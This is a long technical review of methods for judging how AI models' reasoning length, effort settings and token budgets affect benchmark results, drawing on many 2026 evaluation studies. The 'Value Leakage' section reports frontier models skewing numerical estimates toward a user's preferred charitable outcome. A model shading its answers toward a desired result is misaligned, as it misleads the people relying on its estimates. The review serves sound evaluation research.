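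Genakos and Pagliero studied how an athlete's current place in the ranking affects each of these. Athletes took the most risk when they were close behind the leaders. An athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than the same athlete would in first place. Further down, where a medal was less likely, athletes became more cautious, and from about seventeenth place they took no more risk than the leader. Risk-taking also jumped between third place and fourth, the first place without a medal. The difficulty the athletes chose therefore depended on their incentives as well as their ability.

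The effect on performance was harder to estimate because an athlete's form changes from one event to the next, and athletes in better form are more often near the top. When Genakos and Pagliero controlled separately for the athlete, the year and the type of competition, athletes in sixth place were 5 percentage points less likely to lift a given weight than those in first. When they compared each athlete only with himself or herself within a single competition, athletes were 20 points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. This estimate was too high, because a lucky lift improves an athlete's rank and the next attempt then looks poor by comparison. After they corrected for this by using earlier ranks and weights as instruments, athletes were still at least 10 points more likely to lift a given weight when in sixth place than when in first.

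Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 points. Sixth-placed athletes added 1.8 kg, which lowered their chance by about 2 points, but they also performed better at a given weight, which raised it by 10 or more. Their success rate alone would have shown only the net gain of about 8 points.

Genakos and Pagliero suggest that leaders perform worse because of psychological pressure. Success at a given weight was also lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the European Championships, and lower when many rivals had similar scores. Tiredness, measured by the total weight attempted so far, explained little of the effect of rank. The data contain no direct measure of pressure, so this explanation is less certain than the drop in performance itself.

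They used an ordinary linear regression even though each lift either succeeds or fails. A linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, but it made controlling for each athlete's form at each event and using instruments much easier. A model designed for pass-or-fail outcomes, fitted without the instruments, also showed better performance at lower ranks.

The weights were still self-selected, so the estimates rely on the assumption that whatever makes a lift go unusually well or badly did not also influence the weight announced for it. This assumption is plausible because coaches and athletes told Genakos and Pagliero that coaches usually pick the weight and athletes concentrate on lifting it.

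Evaluators of coding agents rarely have a record as good as these announcements. A plan that the agent writes before its first edit would be a closer equivalent than the size of the finished patch, if the agent follows the plan. But plans have no common unit like the kilogram, so an evaluator would have to decide how to measure their difficulty.

### Heckman's model on benchmark tables

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) applies Heckman's model to results from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark scores from machine-learning papers until 2025. Here researchers choose which datasets to report results on, rather than models choosing strategies, but the statistical problem is the same because the scores researchers left out may differ from those they published.

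For each type of task, Howe used the eight datasets that papers reported most often. The outcome equation predicted a method's score on a dataset from its scores on the others, and the choice equation used the same information, with no instrument, to predict whether the paper reported a score at all. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimate of ρ reached its limit of +1 or −1. This more plausibly means that the data could not determine ρ than that the unrecorded reasons for reporting a score were perfectly correlated with the unrecorded influences on it. The estimates from the other five fits differed even in sign, including 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition datasets and −0.90 for machine translation.

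Howe also ran the method on artificial data, where the right answer was known. Neural networks were trained to predict an outcome from examples selected partly for unrecorded reasons. The true ρ was 0.9. The table gives results for the kinds of input selection tended to leave out.

| Method | Average error | Range contained the true value (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.44 | 64% |
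| Reweighting by the true selection probabilities | 0.68 | 43% |
| Heckman's two steps, with an instrument | 0.002 | 89% |
| Heckman's two steps, no instrument | 0.78 | 40% |
| Both equations fitted together, no instrument | 0.58 | 85% |

Reweighting, a common remedy for unrepresentative data, gives more weight to the kinds of example that selection made rare. It made the results worse here because the few such examples that remained had unusual outcomes. In the last row, the predictions at the centres of the ranges were badly off, and the ranges usually contained the true value only because they were very wide.

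These experiments support Howe's view that the lack of an instrument caused the problems with the benchmark tables. The tables also combine different kinds of score from many papers, which may have contributed. Howe suggests using page limits and dataset release dates as instruments. Either could affect which results a paper includes, but later papers, which can report on newer datasets, also tend to have better methods, and venues with different page limits may attract papers of different quality.

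### Why not simply assign the strategy?

For most benchmark comparisons, an evaluator who can rerun the model with assigned strategies does not need these corrections. Assignment shows how each strategy performs on every task, including tasks where no prompt would have changed the model's choice. It also gives more precise estimates. With 1,000 runs per prompt, the estimate of −20 points in the example has a standard error of about 5.5 points. With 1,000 runs per assigned strategy, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the randomised prompt would need roughly six times as many runs to match that.

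If the model sometimes ignores the instruction about which plan to use, however, the evaluator again needs an instrument, which here is the instruction itself. Suppose the model plans coarsely in 90% of runs when told to and in 15% when told not to, and succeeds in 50% and 65% of runs respectively. The instruction lowered success by 15 points and changed the plan in 75% of runs, so the effect of coarse planning in those runs is −15/0.75, or −20 points. Unlike the success rate for compliant runs alone, this estimate avoids selection bias, but it again requires that the instruction affect success only through the plan.

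Evaluators can't rerun a model that the company has withdrawn, so forecasters who want to know how strategy choice has changed over several years will often have only old records. These seldom include a randomised prompt, but they may contain accidental instruments, such as two versions of a scaffold that the evaluators assigned to tasks without regard to difficulty. A change in default settings is a weaker candidate if the company updated the model at the same time.

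Some old records contain scores but no description of how the model approached each task. Gaitonde and Mossel show that, under certain conditions, one can recover how each option's results depend on a task's features without knowing which option produced which result. Their method again assumes perfect choice, meaning that every result comes from the best option available. It also applies to numerical outcomes, not pass/fail ones. If the full transcripts survive, labelling the strategies from them requires fewer assumptions.

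In everyday use, people bring their own files and goals, so an evaluator usually cannot recreate the situation later. A company could still randomise a suggestion or a default setting for a small share of its users, leaving them and the model free to depart from it. It could then estimate the effect of a strategy on real work, for the tasks where the suggestion or default changed the choice of strategy.

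An evaluator cannot directly set some choices, such as how a model divides up a problem while it reasons. A prompt may influence this choice, and an effort setting can push the model toward longer reasoning, but either may also change the quality of the reasoning. The Wald ratio also requires a record of what the model chose. If the reasoning is hidden, an evaluator can measure how much the prompt changed the success rate, but not how many runs made a different choice because of it.

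## What records of freely chosen reasoning can and cannot show

In many studies of AI reasoning, researchers run a model repeatedly, let it set the length of its reasoning, and compare the longer runs with the shorter ones. They neither assign conditions nor use an instrumental variable. These records are easy to get because every evaluation produces them, but whatever makes a run long may also affect its answer.

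### Longer runs and less consistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that fail tend to do so in the same way each time. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, the Python bugs in *SWE-bench Verified*, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

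Their method divides a model's error on a question into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which does not:

error = bias² + variance

The coding tasks are the simplest case because each comes with tests that a repair either passes or fails. If a test passes in a share p of runs, its error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). For example, a test that passes in 20% of runs has an error of 0.80, of which 0.64 is bias² and 0.16 is variance.

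Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = (variance summed over all questions) / (error summed over all questions)

It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same errors in every run and 1 if its errors have no consistent part.

On the multiple-choice questions, the frontier models gave a probability for each option, and the error was the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave the right one. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one 90% in one run and 10% in the next. The average error is 1.20. Averaging the logarithms of each option's probabilities gives a typical answer of 50–50, which has an error of 0.69. The remaining 0.51 is variance, so the error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, is about 42%. A measure based on squared differences produced the same overall pattern.

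Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, they put ten different sets of worked examples before each question and sampled three answers with each set. For the coding tasks, they ran every model 30 times on each of the 500 bugs.

They first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. On questions with longer reasoning, errors were more incoherent, but the models were also less accurate. Models from different families tended to reason longer on the same questions, so sorting by length largely separates hard questions from easy ones.

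The second analysis removed that problem by comparing runs on the same question. For each question, the researchers split a model's runs at the median reasoning length, or at the median number of actions for the coding tasks. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were substantially more incoherent in the longer half.

They also assigned different amounts of reasoning on GPQA, using low, medium and high effort for the OpenAI models and budgets of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. More reasoning improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence. Errors were less consistent when reasoning was naturally longer, but assigning more reasoning mostly made them slightly more consistent.

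### Why the two comparisons differ in direction

The invented figures below show how both results can hold for the same model. The model attempts two coding tasks, each with one test.

| | Shorter half of runs | Longer half of runs | All runs | All runs, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes test 1 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 94% |
| Passes test 2 | 30% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Average pass rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
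| Average bias² | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Average variance | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Error-incoherence | 38% | 58% | 50% | 45% |

In the shorter runs, the model takes its usual approach, which is right for the first task and wrong for the second. In the longer runs, it left that approach, perhaps because an early step went wrong or because it detected a problem, which made the run longer. It then succeeds less often on the first task and more often on the second, so the average pass rate stays the same while the results become less predictable.

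A larger budget affects all the runs, whichever route they take. In the example, it lets the model catch occasional slips on the first task, which removes more variance than bias. Hägele and colleagues similarly suggest that larger budgets allow more backtracking and correction, but they could not check this because companies do not publish how their budgets work. When they counted how often the Qwen3 models wrote "Wait", a possible sign of correction, they found no clear link with error-incoherence on GPQA.

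The difference in incoherence between naturally long and short runs was much larger than the effect of the budgets. In their online summary, Hägele and colleagues describe this as natural "overthinking" increasing incoherence more than budgets reduce it. They treat both as effects of reasoning length, but they controlled the amount of reasoning only in the budget comparison. The median split shows that longer runs are less consistent, but not that stopping them earlier would help. On GPQA, part of the difference in length may not reflect the model's choice, since the worked examples also varied between runs.

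The natural result has another possible explanation. A short, plausible argument may support only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long one may support several. Longer runs would then reach more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Splitting each question's runs at the median does not rule this out. The budget results count slightly against it, because larger budgets should then have scattered the answers more, but better error correction could have hidden that effect. An evaluator could test the explanation by asking a second model to argue for each wrong answer within different length limits.

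Critics also objected to the word "incoherence", which suggests muddled thinking. A program that fails every test in every run scores 0 on this measure, while a model that passes every test in 99% of runs scores 0.99. The measure also doesn't assess whether the steps within one run fit together. In response, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to refer to incoherence in errors and to explain that the measure separates the type of error from how often errors occur.

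That reply addresses the name, but readers still need to see the error rate alongside the measure, especially when comparing models of different ability. Two groups of runs can also have the same average accuracy without being comparable. In the table, both halves pass 60% of the time, but their results on each task differ. What these patterns imply for the risks from AI also depends on assumptions that this experiment did not test.

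### When an unwelcome estimate leads to longer reasoning

Sometimes researchers can see what made a run long. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet with a friend, and that they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad one otherwise. Another version swapped the two causes.

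The threshold was the model's own median answer when the prompt did not mention a bet. A model that ignored the bet would therefore land on the good side half the time. The researchers defined bias, in a different sense from the one above, as

bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

A model whose answers were always on the good side would score 1. Frontier models scored from 0.16 (GPT-5.6) to about 0.8 (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) across nine questions, with 100 answers per question in each direction.

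Betley and colleagues then sorted each model's answers into five equal groups by reasoning length. For most models, bias was lower in the groups with longer reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, this pattern held within eight of the nine questions, so it was not explained by some questions prompting longer reasoning than others. This correlation alone does not show that longer reasoning makes models more objective.

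The reasoning suggested another cause. Most models reasoned for longer and made more separate estimates when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the threshold. First estimates also influenced final answers. With maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 finished on the good side 92% of the time if it had started there and 48% of the time if it had not. These rates correspond to 0.84 and −0.04 on the bias scale.

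These two facts could produce the correlation even if length had no effect. Suppose 70% of runs start on the good side, and 30% of those become long, compared with 70% of the runs that start on the bad side. With the 92% and 48% above, the short runs would have a bias of 0.70 and the long runs 0.40. The unwelcome first estimate would have caused both the extra length and the lower bias.

Although longer runs were less biased, the last estimate within a run was more biased than the first in every model. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, tended to revise its estimates upwards when a high answer would help the good cause and downwards when a low one would. The two comparisons therefore suggest opposite effects of reasoning on bias.

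The effort setting provides better evidence because the experimenter chose it before the model produced any estimate. Claude models were less biased at higher effort, and an unwelcome first estimate cannot explain that. More reasoning went with less bias both when the models chose how much to reason and when the experimenter set the effort. The size of the difference may differ between the two comparisons, because the first one also includes the effect of the model's first estimate.

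### Removing the effect of length

Many other properties of a run change with its length, so when harder problems lead to longer runs, an effect of length can look like an effect of difficulty. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) examines this problem using models' hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal activity at one token. As the model writes, its hidden states trace a path through a space with thousands of dimensions.

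They measured how direct this path was by dividing the straight-line distance between its ends by its total length. A straight path scores 1. A path of random steps scores lower as it gets longer, about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400, because its distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

Suppose a model's path scores 0.10 for directness on an easy problem that takes 100 steps and 0.07 on a hard problem that takes 400. The path for the hard problem is less direct, but if paths of 100 and 400 steps typically score 0.10 and 0.05, it is more direct than is typical for its length.

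To correct for length, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a line for each model that predicted directness from the logarithm of the number of tokens. They subtracted this prediction from the measured directness and correlated the remainder with the problem's difficulty, which they estimated by fitting a Rasch model to the results of 32 language models.

On 500 competitive programming problems, correcting for length changed the median correlation between difficulty and path directness from −0.73 to +0.41 for six models trained to reason. Harder problems had less direct paths overall, but more direct paths for their length. The table gives the corrected medians, including those for comparable models without reasoning training. The logic problems ask whether a set of conditions can all be true at once.

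| | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Reasoning training made a clear difference only in programming, where the gap between the two kinds of model remained after each of four corrections for length, although its size varied. On the same problems, the link between difficulty and directness tended to occur alongside changes of approach and expressions of uncertainty in the written reasoning. This could mean that the models switched strategies on harder problems as well as writing more. But the researchers took both measurements from the same runs, so they could not tell whether one led to the other.

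Correcting for reasoning length also changes what is being measured. If a hard problem makes a model both write more and work differently, subtracting everything that length predicts may remove part of the difference in how it works. Since reasoning length is part of a model's strategy, an evaluator who wants the total effect of a strategy should not correct for it.

Records of agents need similar care, because any given event is more likely to occur in a longer run. If an agent has a 5% chance of searching the web at each step, 64% of its 20-step runs will include a search, compared with 95% of its 60-step runs. If harder tasks take more steps, the agent will seem more inclined to search on them, even though its chance of searching at each step is the same. Dividing the number of searches by the number of steps would correct the comparison in this example, but not if agents search mainly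 at the start of a run.

### Easy, hard and partly solvable questions

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether the link between length and accuracy depends on how hard a question is for the model. They sampled many answers from three small Qwen3 models on two sets of mathematics questions. They called a question hard if the model answered it correctly at most 25% of the time, easy if more than 75% of the time, and partially solvable if in between.

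They then measured, in standard deviations, how far each answer's length was from the average length of the model's correct answers to the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on easy or hard questions. On partially solvable ones, accuracy was highest when the answer was about as long as a typical correct answer, or slightly shorter, and fell when answers were much shorter or longer.

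This is useful evidence against the rule that harder questions always need more reasoning. However, part of the pattern results from how the study defines difficulty. A question counts as hard only if the model rarely solves it, so accuracy on hard questions cannot vary much with reasoning length, and the same is true of easy questions. A question that the model never solves has no correct answers from which to calculate an average length.

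The peak on partially solvable questions could also arise without length affecting accuracy. Suppose correct and incorrect answers to a question are equally common and have the same average length, but the lengths of the incorrect ones have twice the standard deviation, because some runs stop early and others go off track. If both sets of lengths follow bell curves, 67% of answers at the average length will be correct, compared with 31% of answers whose length is two of the correct answers' standard deviations above or below it. An evaluator would see the same peak, even though forcing every answer to the average length might not improve accuracy.

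He and colleagues trained a model with a reward for shorter answers. Accuracy improved on many questions that the original model had solved between 25% and 50% of the time. It stayed about the same or rose slightly on the hardest questions, and fell slightly on the easiest. Chance could account for some of these changes, because a model that was unlucky on a question the first time will usually do better on it the second time, and vice versa. Measuring the original model again on fresh samples would show how much of the change came from the training.

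The researchers also built a training method that uses natural differences in answer length. For each question, it compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of a group of answers, then rewards whichever length did better. This raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over standard training on one mathematics competition, which suggests that natural differences can contain some useful information about whether to make answers longer or shorter. To measure how much that information helps, the researchers would need to compare the method with one that chose between longer and shorter at random.

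### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a change in how long language models freely chose to reason became part of a public argument about whether they can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

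The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without extended reasoning. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

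The researchers took the shrinking effort as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the results as further evidence that even the newest reasoning models could not reliably reason beyond the kinds of problems in their training data.

Critics replied that the test did not separate reasoning from writing out a very long answer. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 8 tokens. Thirteen disks need 8,191 moves, or about 65,500 tokens, which exceeds the models' 64,000-token limit even without any reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) added that some of the test's River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

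The token limit cannot explain the failures on smaller puzzles, since ten disks need only about 8,200 tokens. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing every move would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through the algorithm. At least in these runs, the short reasoning reflected a choice of strategy. Similarly, in an experiment described earlier, a model gave up sooner as a repair task grew longer, until the researchers offered partial credit.

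Accumulated slips could also explain the sudden collapse. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes m moves with probability pᵐ. With p = 99.9%, it would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 36% with ten, and 0.03% with thirteen. Accuracy falls even though the error rate per move stays the same, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. This can explain the falling accuracy, but not why the models reasoned less.

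The original experiment assigned a strategy in one case, when the researchers gave models the correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as they had without it. This suggests that they had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it, although a model that has the algorithm may still choose not to follow it for a thousand moves.

The experiment also prevented models from writing and running code, which removed the strategy that many programmers would choose. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Without tools, o4-mini failed with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, it simulated its first plan, found that the plan didn't work, and went on to solve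 a version with 20 pairs. GPT-4o had the same tool but failed on that version because it ran a flawed plan without checking it properly.

Later studies separated some of these explanations. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) always used ten disks and varied how much of the solution it asked for, starting from the first move, so the answer could grow while the puzzle stayed the same. It also labelled the disks in a random order to prevent models from repeating a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the answers grew, and the results fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. *LEAD* (2026) put the best strategy in the prompt and compared asking for the whole solution at once with asking for one move at a time, which takes the choice of step size away from the model.

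*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the original design to nine kinds of puzzle and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It also attributes collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to errors that compound over a long series of moves. Newer models may collapse only on larger puzzles, but any model with an error rate above zero on each move will collapse if the answer is long enough. This limits how long an answer a model can write without mistakes, but it does not show what the model can do when it is free to write a program.

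### Which comparisons are informative

Comparisons between natural runs are informative for some purposes:

- Predicting failure. If a run is much longer than usual for that model and question, an operator can check it or run the model again, without knowing why it is long.
- Finding out what lengthens a run. Sorting runs by an early event, such as the first estimate, can reveal a cause of both the length and the result.
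- Describing a model's habits. Repeated free runs on the same task show how often it picks each strategy.

They are poor evidence about what would happen if the model reasoned more or less:

- Sorting different questions by length mixes the effect of reasoning with the difficulty of the questions.
- Splitting runs on the same question controls for the question, but not for what happened during the run.
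- Grouping questions by the model's own accuracy, or measuring length relative to its correct answers, can create a pattern by itself.
- Comparing reasoning lengths between models can mislead if some companies release only summaries of the reasoning, as Betley and colleagues warn.

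## Experiments that assign reasoning effort and token budgets

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by setting the amount of reasoning before a run begins, so that nothing during the run can influence it. They can request more or less effort, cap the number of tokens, or stop the model from writing any reasoning, though each method still leaves some decisions to the model.

### A request, a cap and no written reasoning

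| Intervention | What the experimenter fixes | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | The level requested | How much to reason, what to do at each step and when to stop |
| Token budget | The most tokens it can use | How to spend them and whether to finish early |
| No written reasoning | That it writes no reasoning before answering or acting | How it reaches an answer internally and, if it is an agent, how many actions it takes |

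Of the controls an experiment can assign, an effort setting constrains the model's reasoning the least. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to reason and how much. In a long task, most of the reasoning usually comes right after the user's message. Claude may then skip reasoning when it only has to process a tool's output, even at the two highest settings. Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* adds that Claude "still sizes its work to the problem", so two tasks at the same setting can receive very different amounts of reasoning.

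The effort setting can also change how large a model's planned steps are. According to LiteLLM's developer guide *Anthropic Effort Parameter*, Claude tends to combine operations into fewer tool calls at lower effort. Lowering the effort may therefore produce larger steps as well as shorter reasoning.

Companies also build effort settings in different ways, so "high" effort on one model is not the same treatment as "high" effort on another. Sun and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K3 penalised training runs that exceeded a token budget for each problem. DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and distilled them into one. Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning when its budget runs out.

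Omitting the effort setting may also affect a model's measured cost. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 at an explicit high setting with the same model when the request did not mention effort. With five calls on each of 30 competition mathematics problems, the explicit setting cost about 1 cent more per call (interval 0.2 to 2 cents). But Anthropic gives high as Sonnet 5's default and states that requesting the default has exactly the same effect as omitting the setting. Moon's result could be due to chance, or the service may have changed since. Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by always setting the effort explicitly.

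Some token budgets are targets rather than caps. AWS's *Extended thinking* describes the thinking budget for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service as a target that actual use may not match. Other limits are strict but apply to each request separately, so an agent that makes 50 requests gets the full allowance 50 times.

If the model isn't told about its token cap, the cap can only stop the run early. A model that is told may choose a shorter approach from the start, so the cap can also change its choice of strategy.

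### Raising the effort setting

Sun and colleagues ran eight models on four benchmarks, changing the reasoning effort while keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same. The benchmarks contained 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and 44 repairs to real software projects from SWE-Bench Pro.

Higher effort usually improved scores on mathematics and science. Kimi K3, for example, solved 65.7% of the mathematics problems at low effort and 90.7% at its maximum. Higher effort improved agents' scores less consistently. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high, the top setting tested. It solved eight tasks only at high effort and five only at extra high.

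This drop is weak evidence that the extra effort did harm, because each agent ran only once per task at each setting. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks at either setting, and always gets the same result on the rest. When the setting changes, it will on average lose five tasks and gain five by chance. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

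Sun and colleagues checked this with published *DeepSWE* results, which include four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs passed. Claude Sonnet 5 still solved fewer of the 113 tasks at extra high effort (85) than at high effort (90). But the researchers concluded that such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so they do not claim that higher effort made any particular task harder.

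Fixed time and cost limits could explain part of a real decline in scores at higher effort. Terminal-Bench stops each task after a set time, and SWE-Bench Pro's scoring rule counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure. Higher effort generally uses more time and money, so a model can lose points at a higher setting on tasks it would have solved without the limits.

The study gives much stronger evidence that higher effort costs more. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, and the scaffold's average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

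Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found diminishing returns when they ran Kimi K3 on four agent benchmarks. Its success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, and did not measurably improve at maximum effort. Of the extra tokens it used when moving from low to high effort, 69% went to tasks whose outcome did not change and 27% to tasks that went from failure to success. From high to maximum effort, these shares were 81% and 12%.

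Most of the extra reasoning at maximum effort did something relevant to the task, such as exploring or checking, but usually on tasks where the result would have been the same anyway. Zeng and colleagues had another model mark text that Kimi K3 could have left out without losing useful work, and it marked only about a third of the reasoning.

A model that could tell which tasks needed more effort might avoid this expense. Sun and colleagues showed models each task description and asked them to pick the lowest setting at which they could still solve it. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. Starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest after a failed check worked better, matching or beating the highest setting's success rate on every benchmark. However, this method allows two attempts. On *DeepSWE*, GPT-5.6-sol solved 79.9% of tasks with two attempts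 at extra-high effort, compared with 76.8% with a low-effort attempt followed by an extra-high one.

### Raising the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied token budgets hundreds of times larger than some benchmarks normally allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment tested six models, three successive generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT, on five benchmarks. Results for the other two benchmarks, both on cyberattacks, came from earlier tests, one of 10 models and one of 5.

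Each model ran five times per task in each condition, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens in the main experiment and up to 100 million on the cyber benchmarks. When the text of a run grew too long for the model to read at once, it replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that the answer had been saved. The effort setting stayed high throughout, so the study measures the effect of the token budget, not of effort.

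The table shows the average gain when each main benchmark's budget rises from its usual level to the study's cap. Some budgets grew much more than others, so the last column shows the gain per tenfold increase, which is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
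| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores seem to gain little from a larger budget, but the cap tested was only about 1.4 times the usual one. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's score as levelling off if, near the cap, it rose by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at 50 million on a set of 71 hacking challenges. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

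On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while newer ones generally kept improving, though this result rests on only 12 problems. A curve can also flatten at a low score for a different reason than at a high one. On a simulated 32-step network attack, the oldest model tested stopped improving after completing few steps, and the newest stopped after completing most of them.

Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to find out why. On all six benchmarks with enough tasks to analyse, newer models could solve more tasks, counting only those a model solved in at least two separate runs. On five of the six, they also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve, but they needed fewer tokens per solution on only four. A small budget can therefore understate the difference between generations, because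 the newer model runs out of tokens on hard tasks it could have finished.

The researchers calculated the scores for smaller token caps on these curves from the original runs, without running the models again under each cap. They counted a run that first succeeded after 3 million tokens as a failure at 1 million and a success at 5 million. This gives the right score for a 1 million cap only if the model would have worked the same way under that cap.

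Second, a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. The curves can never fall under this rule, so the study could not have detected harm from a larger budget. In the condition without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers scored only the first or last answer. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

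The number of submissions also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting again raised the success rate by 25.2 points when models learned whether they were right and by 9.3 points without that feedback. Part of the benefit of a larger budget on this benchmark is that models can make more guesses.

McFadyen and colleagues also used the recorded runs to estimate how scores would change if an evaluator split one token budget among ten independent runs, instead of using it all on one long run, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, it raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models scored lower.

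### When a small cap changes the ranking

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, studied much smaller budgets. They tested four open models on three sets of mathematics and science questions, with seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. An answer that hit the cap before it was complete counted as wrong. These are the results for three of the caps on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

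| Model | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 42% | 69% | 67% |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 62% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 8% | 79% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48% | 92% | 95% |

LLaMA-3.3 70B has a clear lead at 256 tokens but comes third at 4,096, and both differences are much too large to be due to chance. The prompts never told the models about the cap, so they had no reason to work differently under a smaller one and were just cut off earlier. LLaMA-3.3 70B led at 256 tokens largely because it writes shorter answers, while Qwen-3 32B had usually not finished by that point.

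The smallest model ranked first on the science questions at 512 tokens with 21.2%, although guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%. It led because it finished more often than the other models, so its rank is not evidence that it knew more science.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson checked which leads remained when they compared only the questions that all four models had finished. At 4,096 tokens on GSM8K, this left 1,264 questions, and gpt-oss-20b still led Qwen-3 32B by 95.9% to 93.2%. It also led on the 71 remaining science questions. On a set of harder mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b led with 71.0% when all answers counted, because it finished more of them, but Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7% on the questions that all four models had finished.

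Dropping unfinished answers introduces its own selection bias, since models tend to finish easier questions. Qwen-3 32B failed to finish 59.7% of the science questions even at the highest cap, so the 71 that remained are not a fair sample. A ranking that includes unfinished answers suits a user who will impose the same cap. To find out which model reasons better, it is better to raise the cap until nearly every answer is complete.

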